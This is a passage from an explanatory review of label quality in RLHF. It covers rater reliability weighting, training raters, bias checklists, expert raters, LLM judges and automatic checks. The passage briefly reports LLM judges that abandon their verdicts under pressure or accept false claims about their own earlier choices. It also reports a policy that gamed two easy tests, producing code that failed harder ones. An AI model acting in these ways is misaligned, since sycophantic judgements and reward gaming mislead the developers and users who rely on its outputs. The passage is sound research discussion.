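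Across two models, two datasets, three training methods and three measures, 32 of 36 scores rose and four fell slightly. Fifteen of the rises were statistically significant. The largest came with SimPO, a variant of DPO that had trained badly on HelpSteer2. The remedy roughly doubled Llama 3's unadjusted win rate in that setting, from 12.3% to 25.6%, but this was still below the 31.6% the model had scored before any of this training.

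The HelpSteer2 results also raise a question about why the method works. The dataset does not identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated all the first-listed judgements as one rater's, all the second-listed judgements as another's, and so on. They found consistent differences between these positions but acknowledged that the substitution adds noise. If different people filled the same position on different pairs, the method can't have improved the labels by finding the most careful individuals.

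### Shared bias and minority views

Reliability weighting can reduce random error, but it may make a shared bias worse. Suppose five raters judge the same pairs, and on 20% of them the longer answer is worse. Four raters choose the longer answer on those pairs and the better answer on the rest, while the fifth is always right. The method will treat the majority's choices as correct, score the four biased raters as perfect, and score the careful one as 80% reliable. Her votes will then count for less on all the other pairs too.

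The same thing happens if the five raters differ in values. If four want neutral answers to political questions and one wants direct answers, the method treats her preference as error. It then gives her less influence on factual questions too, where she may be as accurate as anyone. Huang and colleagues say the inferred answer is a statistical summary of the votes and need not be the single correct one. But the method measures reliability by closeness to that summary, so it will score a rater with unusual tastes as unreliable.

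That is a particular concern with these two datasets, because Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement in them to individual preferences. The benchmarks can't show whether minority views lost out, because a win rate averages over many prompts and the automatic evaluator's ratings may match the majority's tastes.

A rater who has judged only a few pairs can also get a misleading score. In MultiPref, the average reliability was 0.65, and Huang and colleagues found that most of the raters who scored below 0.4 had judged too few pairs for a stable estimate. Checking raters against gold questions would avoid both relying on the majority and mistaking differences in taste for errors, if the questions have right answers.

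### Training raters and showing them relevant quantities

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people judge, so that their choices would fit the formula used to learn from those choices. Participants compared short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Everyone learned these values before starting, so the researchers knew what a good clip was.

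A rater can sensibly compare such clips in at least two ways. She can add up the points earned during each clip, or she can judge how far the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best ones available, which the researchers call regret. A clip in which the vehicle collects a coin while driving away from its destination may earn more points than another clip but also have higher regret. Most RLHF methods for tasks with many steps assume that raters add up the points.

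In one experiment with about 40 people per group, one group saw each clip's points total on the screen, another saw its regret, and a control group saw neither. Nobody told the first two groups to use the numbers, but their choices moved significantly closer to whichever rule the numbers reflected. Reward models trained on those choices generally led to better driving than models trained on the control group's. A real developer could not copy this directly, because calculating the numbers requires the scoring rule that the reward model is supposed to learn.

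The researchers therefore tried teaching people to calculate points or regret themselves, with practice and feedback. Each group had ten people, and both kinds of training brought their choices closer to the rule they had learned. Only training in regret led to better driving. The choices of people trained in points also fitted the assumed formula better than the control group's, so a closer fit does not guarantee more useful labels.

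The benefits of training did not always carry over to a new task. Participants learned a rule with the vehicle, then rated clips of a spaceship with different scoring. Those taught to count points still followed their rule more closely than the control group, but those taught about regret did not. The researchers suspect that learning a difficult rule and then a new game tired people out.

For the third change, which took the least effort, the researchers reworded the question "Which path do you prefer?" to encourage one rule or another. Choices moved in the intended direction, but the effect was statistically significant only for some rules in some settings.

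Driving around a grid is very different from judging a chatbot's answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that these rules differ little when a model gives a single answer, and they expect their approach to be most useful for tasks with many steps. For instance, a rater who judges an AI agent halfway through a long programming job has to decide whether to reward the work done so far or the prospects of finishing it.

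### Better measurement or a taught answer

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their methods change only how people apply their underlying goals, not the goals themselves. That is plausible in a game with a published scoring rule, but when people rate a chatbot's answers, it depends on what the raters are taught in training.

If a rater wants working code, showing her that one program passed nine tests and the other passed four helps her choose the program that better fits her goal. But if she likes detailed answers and her training tells her to prefer short ones, her label records the developer's preference. Both methods would raise agreement rates, so a developer can't use agreement to tell them apart. The developer could instead ask raters to explain their goals beforehand and check whether the new labels serve those goals better.

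Whether raters should be taught the desired answer depends on their role. In the first of Coyne's three roles, raters stand in for the designers, so they need to know what the designers want. If raters are supposed to represent the public, such teaching would make their ratings reflect the designers' views instead.

Raters may also adjust their answers without any training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research by Lauren Treiman and colleagues in which people who believed they were training an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they thought it should have. A developer who wants raters' own preferences might therefore need to ask for them explicitly.

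### A checklist for task designers

Draws and colleagues offer a simpler aid, a list of 12 questions for anyone designing a crowdsourcing task. They adapted it from a checklist for business decisions by Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony. Each question covers one bias. Designers check, for example, whether workers can see other people's verdicts, whether some items stand out for irrelevant reasons such as a title in capital letters, and whether workers might overestimate their own ability.

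They tried it on a task in which workers read search results about debated topics, such as whether zoos should exist, and rated how strongly each result supported one side. The checklist led them to suspect three biases. In a pilot with 109 workers, they found signs of two:

| Measure | Pilot | After changes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between workers (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Correlation between workers' own views and their ratings | 0.27 | −0.07 |
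| Correlation between a worker's first rating and the rest | 0.31 | 0.04 |

The second row suggests confirmation bias, the habit of reading one's own opinion into the evidence. The third row suggests anchoring, though a worker who tends to rate everything as supportive would produce the same correlation.

The large apparent improvement is hard to attribute to any one cause because Draws and colleagues made several changes at once. They removed search results that took no clear side, hired only workers with better records, recruited from more countries and raised the number of topics from two to nine. Removing the ambiguous results would probably have raised agreement even if the workers were just as biased. The final group also had only 56 workers, too few to rule out a correlation of about 0.2.

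A developer collecting preference labels could similarly drop close or unclear pairs, which would make the remaining labels look much cleaner. But users will still send the model ambiguous requests, and the labels would contain little guidance on how to answer them.

The checklist helps find possible biases but doesn't show whether they changed any labels. Draws and colleagues applied it to 27 published crowdsourcing studies and judged that irrelevant but eye-catching information could have affected 93% of them, and anchoring 81%. Only eight of the studies discussed such biases.

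### Experts in place of crowd workers

Experts can correct mistakes that come from ignorance. In the trial with product reviews, for example, models trained on experts' labels did better than models trained on labels from two commercial vendors. A doctor is also more likely than a crowd worker to notice that a confident answer recommends a dangerous dose.

Expertise helps less when raters disagree about something other than facts. A doctor has no special authority on whether a medical answer should be blunt or gentle, and her patients might choose differently. MultiPref's raters included domain experts, and many of the disagreements in that dataset were about length, format and aesthetic taste. Experts may also share a professional habit, such as a liking for technical language, which would bias their labels in the same direction.

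### LLM judges in place of people

LLM judges are cheap and don't get tired, but their choices can be unstable too. The fifteen models in Wu's test gave way to pressure at a median rate of 91.4%. But nine of them almost never accepted a calm false claim about which answer they had chosen, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time.

These judges could still see their own explanations, so they only had to notice a contradiction in the text. Wu repeated the test after having the judges state their choice without a reason. Four judges then became significantly more likely to accept the false claim, including DeepSeek-R1, whose acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six judges still caught nearly every false claim.

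Changing a verdict under pressure is sometimes reasonable, since many of the pairs are close and another person's opinion is some evidence. But the experimenter said only that the other answer was much better and gave no reason. If a judge changes its verdict nearly every time, its final verdicts reflect the experimenter's preference instead of its own.

In ordinary use, a developer's program requests a verdict from the judge once and records it without disputing it, so Wu's result doesn't mean that 91.4% of machine-made labels are unreliable. The result is a stronger warning against systems in which people discuss a verdict with the judge, or in which the answers being judged contain appeals to the reader.

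A judge that stayed consistent under pressure could still be biased. In the trial by Bharadwaj and colleagues, LLM judges chose flattering answers more often than people did. A developer who uses one model to label a whole dataset is in effect using one rater with one set of biases. Using several models would help only where their biases differ.

### Automatic checks

The most complete way to remove rater error is to reward answers that pass an automatic check, but the check has to cover what users want. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, a policy rewarded for passing two easy tests wrote programs that often failed harder tests and were difficult to read.

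A program can check only part of an open-ended task. It can confirm that a letter of condolence has fewer than 200 words and spells the dead man's name correctly, but not that the letter is kind. To assess qualities like kindness, a developer still needs a person's judgement or a model that imitates it.

Questions of value are even harder to check with a program. A program might detect whether an answer about abortion takes a side, but the developer must first decide whether taking a side is good. The developer then makes a decision that the raters would otherwise have made, and any bias in it will affect every answer the program checks.
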